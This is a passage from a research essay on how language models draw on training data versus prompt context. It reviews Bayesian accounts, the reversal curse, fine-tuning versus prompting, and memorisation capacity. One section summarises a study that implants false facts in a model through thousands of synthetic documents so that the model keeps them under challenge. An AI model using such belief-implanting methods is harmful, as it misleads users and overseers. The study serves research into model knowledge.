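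Their own method uses an adapter only temporarily. The adapter learns to compress a document into a sixteenth as many artificial tokens. The program then discards the adapter and keeps those tokens' keys and values, which the unmodified model can use like part of a prompt. Each document needs a separate training run, with 45 passes over about 4,000 examples.

### The same document on both sides

In *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for counting a memory as part of the parameters rather than the prompt. The memory must consist of continuous numbers, a separate process must have produced it, and it must enter the model as a distinct object when the model answers. An adapter meets all three conditions. The stored keys and values of an ordinary prompt fail the second, because the model produces them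 as it reads the prompt. Full fine-tuning fails the third, because it merges the new material into the existing weights.

By this rule, the artificial tokens of Li and colleagues would seem to be a memory in the parameters, since a separate training run produces them. Li and colleagues describe them as standard input for a model whose weights stay frozen. Both descriptions are accurate, so the label alone settles little. The tests of variation, look-up and removal are more informative:

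| Where the document is | Can it vary between requests? | Can the model quote it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Yes | Usually | Delete the text |
| In weights updated during reading, as in Tandon and colleagues | Yes | Only what is still in the window | Reset the weights |
| In an adapter, as in Charakorn and colleagues | Yes | In part | Unload the adapter |
| In the original training data | Only with a new model | Rarely, apart from famous passages | No simple way |

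The narrow context includes only a document in the prompt, while the wide context could include all four. An adapter made from a tenant's lease is like a prompt because the tenant can load it for one question and unload it for the next. It is more like training data when the tenant asks for the exact wording of a clause.

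## Training data as prior belief and the prompt as evidence

In another account of how training data and prompt combine, training gives the model expectations about the kinds of text people produce, and the prompt is evidence about which kind it has to continue. This account depends on what the model has learned, whereas the algebra that rewrites trained weights as a memory, or a prompt as a change to the weights, holds whatever a model has learned. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed the account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

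In an example from Xie and colleagues, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although "a physicist" would also be true and the prompt doesn't name the task. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model has learned, among many other patterns, that short biographies go from a name to a nationality. The two examples indicate that this pattern applies.

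Let $z$ stand for a kind of source, such as biographies of this type. Suppose that each training text arises in two steps. First comes a choice of source, with probability $P(z)$, and then the source produces the text $x$, with probability $P(x\mid z)$. The probability that $y$ comes next is then an average over sources:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x),\qquad P(z\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z'}P(x\mid z')\,P(z')}.$$

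The second equation is Bayes' rule. The prior, $P(z)$, is the probability of a source $z$ before anyone has seen the text $x$, and the posterior, $P(z\mid x)$, is its probability afterwards.

The training penalty favours this average, though nobody programs it into the model. Suppose 30 per cent of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with one token and 70 per cent with another. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.3, the average penalty is 0.61. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 0.76. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, and if the texts arose in the two steps above, those frequencies are the averages in the formula. The formula is an identity about the texts, and applying it to a model adds the claim that the model's probabilities come close to those averages.

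If each example in a prompt is four times as likely under "name, nationality" as under "name, occupation", three examples multiply the odds of the first pattern over the second by 64. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples, the right pattern becomes far more likely than the others. Such prompts are unnatural, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the proof requires each example to provide more information about the pattern than the jump obscures. Longer examples make this easier. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the right pattern occurs there.

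They tested the theory on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five patterns. Small models learned to pick out the pattern from a prompt, and did so better with more and longer examples. A model trained on only one pattern gained nothing from examples, and a model trained on all five failed when the prompt followed a new one. One result fits the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models of 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out text equally well, but the larger one was right on 88.7 per cent of the prompts and the smaller on 84.6. The two should have done about the same if all that mattered was how well a model fits its training text.

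### A wrong date as evidence

The question about the Berlin Wall shows how much one token can reveal about a text's source. Suppose the text so far is "Why did the Berlin Wall fall in", which could come from a careful writer, a mistaken writer or a work of fiction. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Kind of source | Prior | Chance of writing "1987" next | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
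| Careful writer | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.02 |
| Mistaken writer | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.00400 | 0.93 |
| Fiction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00020 | 0.05 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by 0.00429, the sum of all the products. Careful writers produce most texts about the Wall, but they give this year so rarely that a mistaken writer is now by far the most likely source.

This result depends on the model having learned the right date. A model that had never learned when the Wall fell might assign "1987" the same probability, 0.05, for careful writers as for mistaken ones. The posterior for the careful writer would then stay at 0.91, and "1987" would not suggest an error. The many training documents that say 1989 therefore both make "1987" a sign of error and supply the year for a correction.

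Now suppose the same question begins with "In the novel,". Assume that one in a thousand careful writers, one in a thousand mistaken writers and one in five fictional sources would open a question this way, and that the opening doesn't change any group's chance of writing 1987. The posteriors become 0.002 for the careful writer, 0.09 for the mistaken one and 0.91 for fiction. The wrong year is now hardly a sign of error, and the best continuation is probably about the plot.

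### Recognising a mistake and correcting it

Even with a posterior of 0.93 for the mistaken writer, the reply still depends on the other factor, $P(y\mid x,z)$, which for a base model reflects how texts with such mistakes usually continue. On a forum, one person might correct the year, and another might explain the events of 1987 without noticing the mistake.

Suppose a correction follows 30 per cent of the mistaken writers' questions, half of the careful writers' slips and none of the fiction. The base model then corrects the date with probability

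$$0.02\times 0.5+0.93\times 0.3+0.05\times 0=0.29.$$

Even complete certainty that the writer was mistaken would raise this only to 0.30. If post-training raises the 0.3 to 0.95, the total becomes 0.89, although the model has learned nothing new about Berlin. One can also describe post-training as adding another kind of source, the transcript of a helpful assistant, which the chat format's special tokens identify. Only tests can show how often real assistants correct a false date.

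*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026), a paper on Hume and causal learning, makes the same distinction using two programs. Each receives an example that reveals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and then reports the bit with full confidence. The first program uses the bit to classify new cases and is always right. The second classifies as if the bit were always 0, so it fails whenever the bit is 1, even though its reported probabilities are identical to the first program's. Similarly, a language model's internal vectors could contain good evidence that a date is wrong while the model still answers as if the date were right.

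### Simulated writers

The pseudonymous writer janus has popularised a more vivid version of this account, the simulator view, which compares a base model to a law of physics. The same law governs a falling rock and a person walking to work, and it doesn't share the person's aims. The model can likewise continue a text by an expert, a fool or a villain without being any of them. The prompt sets the scene, and the model continues it one token at a time. After a pupil's question about 1987, the model could produce a teacher who corrects the year or a classmate who makes the same mistake.

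The comparison helps people avoid treating a base model as one person with one set of beliefs. But the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that it adds much to a plainer description, in which the model predicts how the prompt would continue if it had appeared in the training data. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when a prompt concerns something that nobody has written down. Suppose it describes a very expensive experiment that nobody has run and ends with the heading "Results". A model that simulated the world would give the real outcome, but Barnes expects the model to give the results that a person would have made up if such a report had somehow got into the training data. She thinks a prompt that never occurred there has no well-defined correct continuation.

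A 2023 follow-up, *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, supports Barnes with reviews of films that don't exist. ChatGPT was prompted to write them in the voices of truthful characters such as Spock. A truthful character should say it doesn't know the film, but ChatGPT's characters reviewed it. People online seldom answer questions about films they haven't seen, so the training data contains many opinions and few admissions of ignorance.

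Readers defended the simulator view in the comments. They suggested that ChatGPT might have been simulating Spock in a world where the film exists, or a skewed sample of people who do have an answer. This defence works, but only because the defenders borrow from Barnes. The idea of a simulation doesn't determine which world to simulate, so they work that out from what people post online.

In the averaging formula, a source $z$ has to include how a text came to be in the training data as well as who wrote it. Wu cites a related 2021 finding by Paik and colleagues that text-only models' answers about the colours of objects matched frequencies in text more closely than they matched people's judgments. Writers seldom mention that a sheep is white, and they may also seldom mention that a stranger got a date wrong. If most readers who notice the error move on without correcting it, a base model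 will produce fewer corrections than the number of well-informed readers would suggest.

### Text that the model infers

Barnes's best example is a prompt that introduces a blog post about large language models, titled "The Future Of NLP" (natural language processing), and asks what the post says about the history of the field. The prompt doesn't include the post, but the model still replied that the post mentions how rapidly the field has evolved over the past few decades, and that it lists applications such as machine translation and document summaries.

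Barnes thinks this happens partly because some training documents are missing text that was in an image or was stripped out by the software that prepared the data. Suppose that for every training document in which people discuss a post that is only a title, there are 100 in which the post is missing. The probability that this prompt is also missing its post is then 100/101, or about 99 per cent, so the best prediction is an answer from someone who has read the post. One commenter gave much the same explanation. Another said that they would have taken the prompt as a request to invent the post, and that the words "the following is the entire text" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

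The invented post is an odd kind of context. Nobody ever wrote it, so it is in neither the narrow context (the context window) nor the wide one (which includes the training data), yet the answer makes sense only if the post exists. Training supplied the expectation that such a post would exist and a rough idea of what posts with such titles contain.

Barnes expects this error to be easier to train away than a wrong guess about a fact. A model quotes a post in its prompt by copying earlier tokens, which is a different computation from making up a quotation, so training should be able to distinguish the two. The commenter who had offered the explanation thought the two errors differed only in degree, because in both the model is conditioning on too little information. Barnes seems to be right, because a model can check whether a passage is in its prompt, but it usually can't check whether a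 date it remembers is true.

### What training contributes and what the prompt contributes

Researchers need sources with exactly known probabilities to test how closely models follow Bayes' rule. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) first trained one small model on sequences of tosses from coins that came up heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, and another on tosses from coins with every possible bias. After ten heads in a row, an ideal predictor with the first model's training should give heads a probability of 0.80, because no coin in that training comes up heads more often. With the second model's training, it should give heads a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92.

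Both models behaved almost exactly like the ideal predictors. On coins of the first kind, knowing that only two biases occur should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions, and the first model saved 2.293 compared with the second. (A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.)

Training data and the prompt provide different information here, even to an ideal predictor. Each sequence comes from a new coin, so the training data can show which biases are common but not the bias of the coin in the prompt. Adding one sequence from an 80-per-cent coin to a million training sequences would make almost no difference, while the same tosses in the prompt would identify the coin.

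Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, took this division to an extreme. They trained a model with 300 million weights on 150 billion tokens of artificial sequences, each from a freshly generated random program, and on no human language. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. At first, the model needed eight bits to encode each byte, the same as guessing at random among the 256 possible values. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. The models in Xie and colleagues' experiments had failed on prompts with new patterns, but they had trained on five patterns, while this model never saw the same pattern twice.

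Such a model could state when the Berlin Wall fell only if the prompt contained the date. Its training data affects every prediction but would be useless for looking things up. An ordinary language model learns both expectations about kinds of text and a great many facts from training. The claim that the training data is part of the prompt sounds much more natural for the facts than for the expectations.

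### Small models that match Bayes' rule

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks where the correct posterior is known and memorising the training data can't help. Small transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the correct uncertainty. Simpler networks of the same capacity, without attention, had errors orders of magnitude larger.

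In those tasks, the kind of source was fixed. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests whether a model can also infer the kind, as it has to with a wrong date. In one task, a rule maps each number from 0 to 15 to a number in the same range. Half the time, the rule adds the same amount to every number, starting again at 0 after 15. The other half, it is one of about 20 trillion arbitrary one-to-one pairings. If the first example is 3 → 8, both kinds of rule are still equally likely. If the second is 10 → 15, "add 5" was certain to produce it, but only one in 15 of the arbitrary pairings that fit the first example would have. The odds for addition are now 15 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. A third example that fits addition multiplies the odds by 14, raising the probability to 99.5 per cent.

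A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this task, with an average error of 0.12 bits in its uncertainty. Its error was 0.01 bits on rules that swap the numbers in pairs. Dalal and colleagues then gave the numbers new arbitrary names in every sequence and listed the names in order at the start. The model still recognised swaps, but neither it nor a model 112 times as large could recognise addition at all. An exact Bayesian predictor would have succeeded, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on what the numbers are called. The model also succeeded when the new names stayed the same in every sequence. The match with Bayesian prediction therefore holds only where training has taught the model to compute how well each source explains the evidence.

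Dalal and colleagues also tested leading commercial models on these tasks. The models' probabilities moved in the right direction, but their errors were about 55 times as large as those of the specially trained model. The researchers call that figure directional because they could measure the commercial models only roughly.

A model might match an ideal predictor under ordinary conditions for some other reason, so failing in the same way is stronger evidence. Feder and Urbanke trained models on sequences in which each token stood for two symbols, and each symbol changed independently of the other. They then scrambled the token labels so that the symbols were no longer independent. After 1,024 tokens, an ideal predictor with the original expectations still lost 2.30 bits per token compared with one that knew the new source, and the transformer lost 2.31.

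No prompt, however long, could fix this, because both predictors had ruled out the true source from the start. Similarly, if the prior for fiction in the Wall example were zero, the words "In the novel," could never make fiction likely, since zero times anything is zero.

Feder and Urbanke are cautious about what their results imply for language models. Their largest model had 26 million weights and their longest sequence had 64 tokens, and they note that an equal loss doesn't prove that the model computes posteriors internally. They also expect the match to break down when the training texts are not fresh samples from a stable family of sources. Web text probably doesn't meet that condition, because it contains many copies and its topics change from year to year.

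### The order of the evidence

If a language model follows Bayes' rule, the order of independent examples in its prompt shouldn't matter. For instance, a coin that comes up heads with probability $p$ produces each sequence of two heads and a tail with probability $p^2(1-p)$, so every order gives the same posterior. Researchers can check whether order matters on a full-size model without knowing its training data.

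This rule did not hold even for Xie and colleagues' small models. Reordering the same four examples changed the models' accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the rule. If a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, for example, a model can predict the next patient's result directly, or first make up results for some of the others and then predict. The made-up results contain no new information, so the prediction should stay the same on average. Falck and colleagues found cases in which the average prediction changed with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their simple artificial tasks, predictions could be stable over short runs of made-up data and then drift over longer ones. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

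Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out an exact match and ask how much the mismatch worsens predictions. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with the examples in one order and 0.5 in another. Its average penalty is 0.40. If a program averages the two probabilities first, the penalty for the resulting 0.7 is 0.36. Having to pick one order therefore adds 0.04 to the average penalty.

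In their tests, the penalty was usually small. After 256 random zeros and ones, the loss of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions was 0.020 bits higher than that of the ideal ones, after a small adjustment to keep every probability above zero. On 1,200 exam questions from the MMLU test, averaging over 16 orders of the examples raised accuracy from 69.9 to 70.1 per cent, which could be chance. When a model had to answer from retrieved passages, the order of the passages had a larger effect, about ten times as large for Qwen as for Llama 3.1 8B.

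The models' predictions after short prompts suggest that they don't just copy the frequencies in the prompt. After a single token from a list of four, copying the frequencies would give the other three a probability of zero. The Bayesian predictor that Chlon and colleagues used gives those three a combined probability of one half, and the models also gave substantial probability to tokens that hadn't yet appeared. This difference is visible only in short prompts, because the two methods agree once the prompt contains hundreds of tokens.

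The order effects come from the information about word order that transformers receive with each token. Order had no effect on small models that Chlon and colleagues trained without this information. When they restarted Qwen's position numbers at the beginning of each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21. But on a task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the average penalty from 0.12 to 0.66. A language model needs word order to tell a question from the reply that corrects it, and some sensitivity to the order of independent examples may be a side effect of that ability. The Bayesian account is still a good approximation for prompts of this kind.

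### Whether training is itself conditioning

All these tests concern what a finished model does with a prompt. The claim that training data belongs to the context also requires the model to treat the training data $D$ as evidence. Wu, discussing the results of Agarwal and colleagues, points out that this doesn't follow from the model's predictions, because a model can predict almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires even if its training by gradient descent didn't apply the rule to the weights.

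Wu doesn't develop the point, but the difference is easy to write down. A predictor that conditioned on $D$ would consider every possible setting $w$ of the weights and average their predictions:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\int P(y\mid x,w)\,P(w\mid x,D)\,dw.$$

Training instead produces a single setting, $\theta(D)$, and the model answers with $P_{\theta(D)}(y\mid x)$. Suppose two settings fit the training data equally well, and one gives "1989" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. The average is 0.7, but a training run ends up near one of the two settings, so the model gives "1989" a probability of about 0.9 or 0.5.

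The order of the training data can matter far more than the order of examples in a prompt. After Irie and colleagues trained their network on digits and then on clothes, it lost much of its ability to recognise digits. A predictor that had conditioned on both sets would have reached the same beliefs in either order, and would still have recognised the digits.

The formula $P(y\mid x,D)$ therefore correctly states what the answer depends on, but it also suggests that the training data $D$ and the prompt $x$ serve equally as evidence. For an ideal predictor, they would. A report from November 1989 would count for as much in the training data as in the prompt, provided the predictor could tell the report apart from the text it had to continue. Training a model by gradient descent does not guarantee that it will give the report equal weight in both places.

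## The same text in the prompt and in the training data

If training data were part of every prompt, a model could use a fact equally well whether the fact was in its prompt or its training data. Researchers can test this by putting a fact in one model's prompt, training another copy of the model on it, and asking both the same questions. They usually have to invent the facts, because the model may already have learned real ones.

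### Facts in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that began with the name and 30 that began with the description, each in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be turned round. The largest GPT-3 model gave these percentages of right answers:

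| Order of the fact | Fine-tuned, question in the same order | Fine-tuned, question in reverse | Fact in the prompt, question in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 97 and 100 per cent with the fact in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the right name was no more probable than a random one, and a larger training set of 40,000 examples didn't help.

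Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it got 79 per cent of them right. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Web pages presumably say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer far more often than they say that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, but this evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained.

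The dual form, which rewrites a layer's weights as a list of training inputs and error signals, suggests a reason. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of" pairs inputs that contain information about the name with error signals that make the description more likely. Nothing in that sentence trains the model to produce the name from the description, because the name comes first. In a prompt, the description's tokens can attend to the name before them, so their vectors can contain information about it. When a later question matches the description, the model can then retrieve the name. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation for the failure after training.

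If this is right, a model that doesn't learn from left to right should avoid the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. The model answered reversed questions at every size of training set, and did about 4 per cent better on them than on questions in the original order. The reversal curse therefore seems to come from left-to-right training, and storing facts in weights doesn't necessarily cause it.

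### The whole training set in the prompt

The GPT-3 comparison favored the prompted model, which had the relevant fact just before the question, after three worked examples, while the fine-tuned model had to find the right celebrity among dozens. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the conditions more equal in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents and compared it with a copy that had the same documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt included only an eighth of the documents, because the documents overlapped and long prompts made the model less accurate. They scored both models by which of several possible answers each gave the highest probability.

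| Dataset | Training material | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 3,600 examples from Berglund and colleagues | Find the name from the description |
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with 10 introductions | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How are troff and yomp related? |
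| Taxonomy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for the real ones | Rephrasings, reversals, syllogisms, and categories with only one stated fact |

On the celebrities, the prompted model was almost perfect and the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. Each question had four possible names, so guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it preferred names that training had taught it to produce, whatever the description. Its failure was therefore partly due to a bias towards those names, as well as the missing link from description to name.

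The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar words make a long prompt harder to use, and when they gave the celebrities nonsense names, the prompted model's score fell considerably. On the syllogisms, the fine-tuned model scored above chance, but the prompted one scored much higher. The fine-tuned model may have succeeded partly by word association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without using any logic, but word association gives wrong answers for most kinds of syllogism.

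Fine-tuning did best on the taxonomy. The prompted model was still ahead overall, but the fine-tuned one answered some reversed questions correctly, at a rate above chance. Other facts in the articles may have helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, and could use that to infer that "eagles are a type of bird". Categories with only one stated fact remained hard with either method. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so the prompt's advantage also depends on how well a model can use a long prompt.

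Lampinen and colleagues found a way to close much of the gap. Before fine-tuning, they put the documents in a model's prompt and had it write out what followed from them. For example, it could infer from "trillips are taller than zax" that zax are shorter than trillips, and it could link one document to the others. Adding these inferences to the training data brought the fine-tuned model close to the prompted model on the celebrities and often past it on the taxonomy. The additions contained no new information about the invented world. They stated conclusions that the prompted model could work out while answering, but that the fine-tuned model could mostly give only if they had been in its training data.

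These results concern fine-tuning on small, artificial sets of facts. The web repeats the date of the Berlin Wall's fall in many wordings, with the date sometimes before the event and sometimes after it, and this has much the same effect as the added inferences. Models are therefore unlikely to have the trouble with "What fell in Berlin on 9 November 1989?" that they had with naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

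### Writing the facts down before answering

Models that reason before they answer can make better use of facts learned in training. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about 350 invented categories. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to search its memory by writing out its reasoning. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It also improved on a second set of categories, which it had seen only in fine-tuning. Adding written-out inferences to the training data for the first set did not improve results on the second.

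To work out whether dogs are warm-blooded, such a model can write that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, which copies both facts into the narrow context. The model would not need to do this if it could use facts from its training as readily as text in the prompt.

Pure reversals were still hard because a model has to find a fact before it can write it out. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, one model went through the celebrities by name, recalled each one's description and checked whether it matched. It ruled out Tessa Montgomery, whom it recalled as a hoverboard racer, and Tyler Oakridge, whom it recalled as having walked on Mars. This method sometimes worked with the 120 names in the dataset, but accuracy on a single attempt was low and well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. A model trained on the web has far more names to try. *A Theoretical Analysis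 of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) argues more generally that reasoning can help a model use evidence already available to it, but doesn't guarantee that a reversed question will retrieve a fact from the weights.

### Conclusions that appear in no document

Other experiments favour the wide meaning of context. The primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when the steps are not in the context window. One example is asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. She was born in 1989, the year Camilo José Cela won. A model that names Cela without writing any reasoning has probably combined two facts from its training, although its training data could also have contained the answer itself.

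*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can learn a rule that its training data never stated, so the model cannot simply copy the answer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers from an unnamed function. For the function $x+14$, 3 goes with 17 and 20 goes with 34. The model needs more than one pair to identify the function, because the first pair also fits $5x+2$, which would turn 20 into 102. With no pairs in the prompt and no written reasoning, the fine-tuned model could write the function as a line of Python, find the input for a given output, and combine the function with others. It did this for other simple functions too, such as $3x+2$ and $1.75x$.

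The model had stored information about the pairs in its weights and could use it in new ways, much as it might have used a list of the pairs in the prompt. Sindlinger and colleagues' language model may be a less clear case of the same thing, since it could still recall many facts after they had removed the sentences stating them.

This ability is uneven, however. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studied questions that need two stored facts, like the one about the Nobel Prize. Models combined the facts reliably when the second step followed the pattern of their training and always failed otherwise. When they failed, the lower layers still worked out the intermediate item (the year 1989 in the example). The upper layers had also learned the second fact, but mainly as something to output, and didn't use it to reason further.

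Unwritten reasoning of this kind also appears late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models a simple two-step question about birth years without letting them write down the intermediate person. Most did little better than guessing. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, began to show the ability, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Leading models are larger and train on far more text, so these results are better evidence of how slowly the ability develops than of what the best models can do now.

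### False facts that survive a challenge

Training can also make a fact more persistent than a prompt does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, rather than 350 °F. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents in which it was true, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and fine-tuned the model on these and as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they had Claude write 20 prompts that asserted the fact as convincingly as possible, and used the most effective one.

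Both methods influenced more than direct answers. A model given the false baking temperature could use it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. But when the researchers challenged the models, the prompted ones often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned ones usually kept it. The researchers told the models to disregard what they had learned and answer from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, or had another model argue against it over four turns. In a test with a different model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning made hardly any difference.

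Training implanted the least plausible facts less firmly. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal vectors to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news dated after the model's original training data ended.

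The comparison is unbalanced because it sets 40,000 documents against one prompt. The documents also spelled out many of the fact's consequences, as the added inferences did in Lampinen and colleagues' work, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was important. Still, the difference in persistence makes sense, because a claim in the prompt has a visible source that the model can treat as mistaken, while a claim learned from thousands of documents is recalled without one.

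### Passages that models can recite

A prompt preserves the exact wording of a text as well as its facts. Trained models can sometimes recite passages from their training data too. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that this is more common when the model is larger, when the training data contains more copies of the passage, and when the prompt includes a longer piece of it. Each relationship is roughly log-linear, so going from 10 copies to 100 raises the rate of recitation about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

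A user who supplies the opening of a speech is more likely to get the rest from the model than one who supplies only three words of it. Training data is harder to search than a prompt because the user often needs to have part of the passage already.

Reciting a passage doesn't prove that the model trained on it, though. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text with duplicates removed, then gave them the start of a passage and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but those trained on large datasets completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had not trained on. Some text is predictable enough that a model can complete it by general skill, as it can complete a sum it has never seen. A model can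 likewise produce the standard wording of a lease without remembering any particular lease.

### Bits per weight

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues used text that no general skill could predict. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a list of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains $64\times 11=704$ bits. If a compression program using a trained model's probabilities could store a sequence in 104 bits, the model has memorised the other 600.

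The total amount memorised is the sum of these savings over the whole training set. As the training set grew, the total rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took the highest value as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25.1 million bits, enough for some 35,700 complete sequences. This is 3.65 bits per weight, close to their overall estimate of 3.6. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

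Later estimates depend on what the model stores and how researchers train it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight in adapters, the small add-on matrices that can hold a document. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each invented fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

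Basareh and colleagues argue that such figures understate how much a model can store. They trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing them each fact as many as 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with the length of its internal vectors. However, their count of weights leaves out the table that gives each name its own vector, which grew with the number of facts. Few facts on the web appear 40,000 times. The result is a good reason to doubt that 3.6 is a universal constant, but storage is still limited, because a weight kept in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits.

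### The model and its corpus

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the scale of the smaller Llama 3 model. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store

$$\frac{8\times 10^9\times 3.6}{8}=3.6\times 10^9\ \text{bytes},$$

or 3.6 gigabytes. They put the training data at about 7 terabytes, which is less than half a byte per token and so presumably describes compressed text. The model's whole capacity is about 0.05 per cent of that. If it stored nothing but compressed text, it would have room for 7.7 billion tokens, or one in every 1,900 that it trained on. Using all 16 bits of every weight would raise the share only to 0.23 per cent.

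Even so, 7.7 billion tokens would fill a million-token context window 7,700 times. The weights can hold far more than a prompt can, but they cannot hold most of the training text word for word.

Facts take much less space to store than documents. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that picking one founding year from about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, that is the capacity of two or three weights, not counting what it takes to link the year to the right institution. Storing 1989 for the fall of the Berlin Wall should take about as much space, and no more when a million documents repeat it. The model can therefore keep what many newspaper reports from November 1989 have in common and lose nearly all of their sentences.

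Rarer facts share the limited capacity that remains. Li asked 93 models with published weights up to 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size, although smaller models have been catching up with larger ones on reasoning tests. The trend with size fits the idea that each obscure fact takes up some capacity, but larger models often train on more text too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name both the field and one work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

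For an ordinary document, it may be impossible to tell whether the model trained on it. A standard test classifies a text as training data if the model predicts it unusually well. Morris and colleagues derived a formula for how the test's accuracy should fall as the corpus outgrows the model's capacity, and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The formula predicts that the test is no better than chance once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, and the 8-billion-weight model trained on nearly 1,900. This result applies to the average text and this kind of test. A passage that the corpus repeats thousands of times can still leave a clear trace.

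## When the prompt contradicts or excludes what was learned in training

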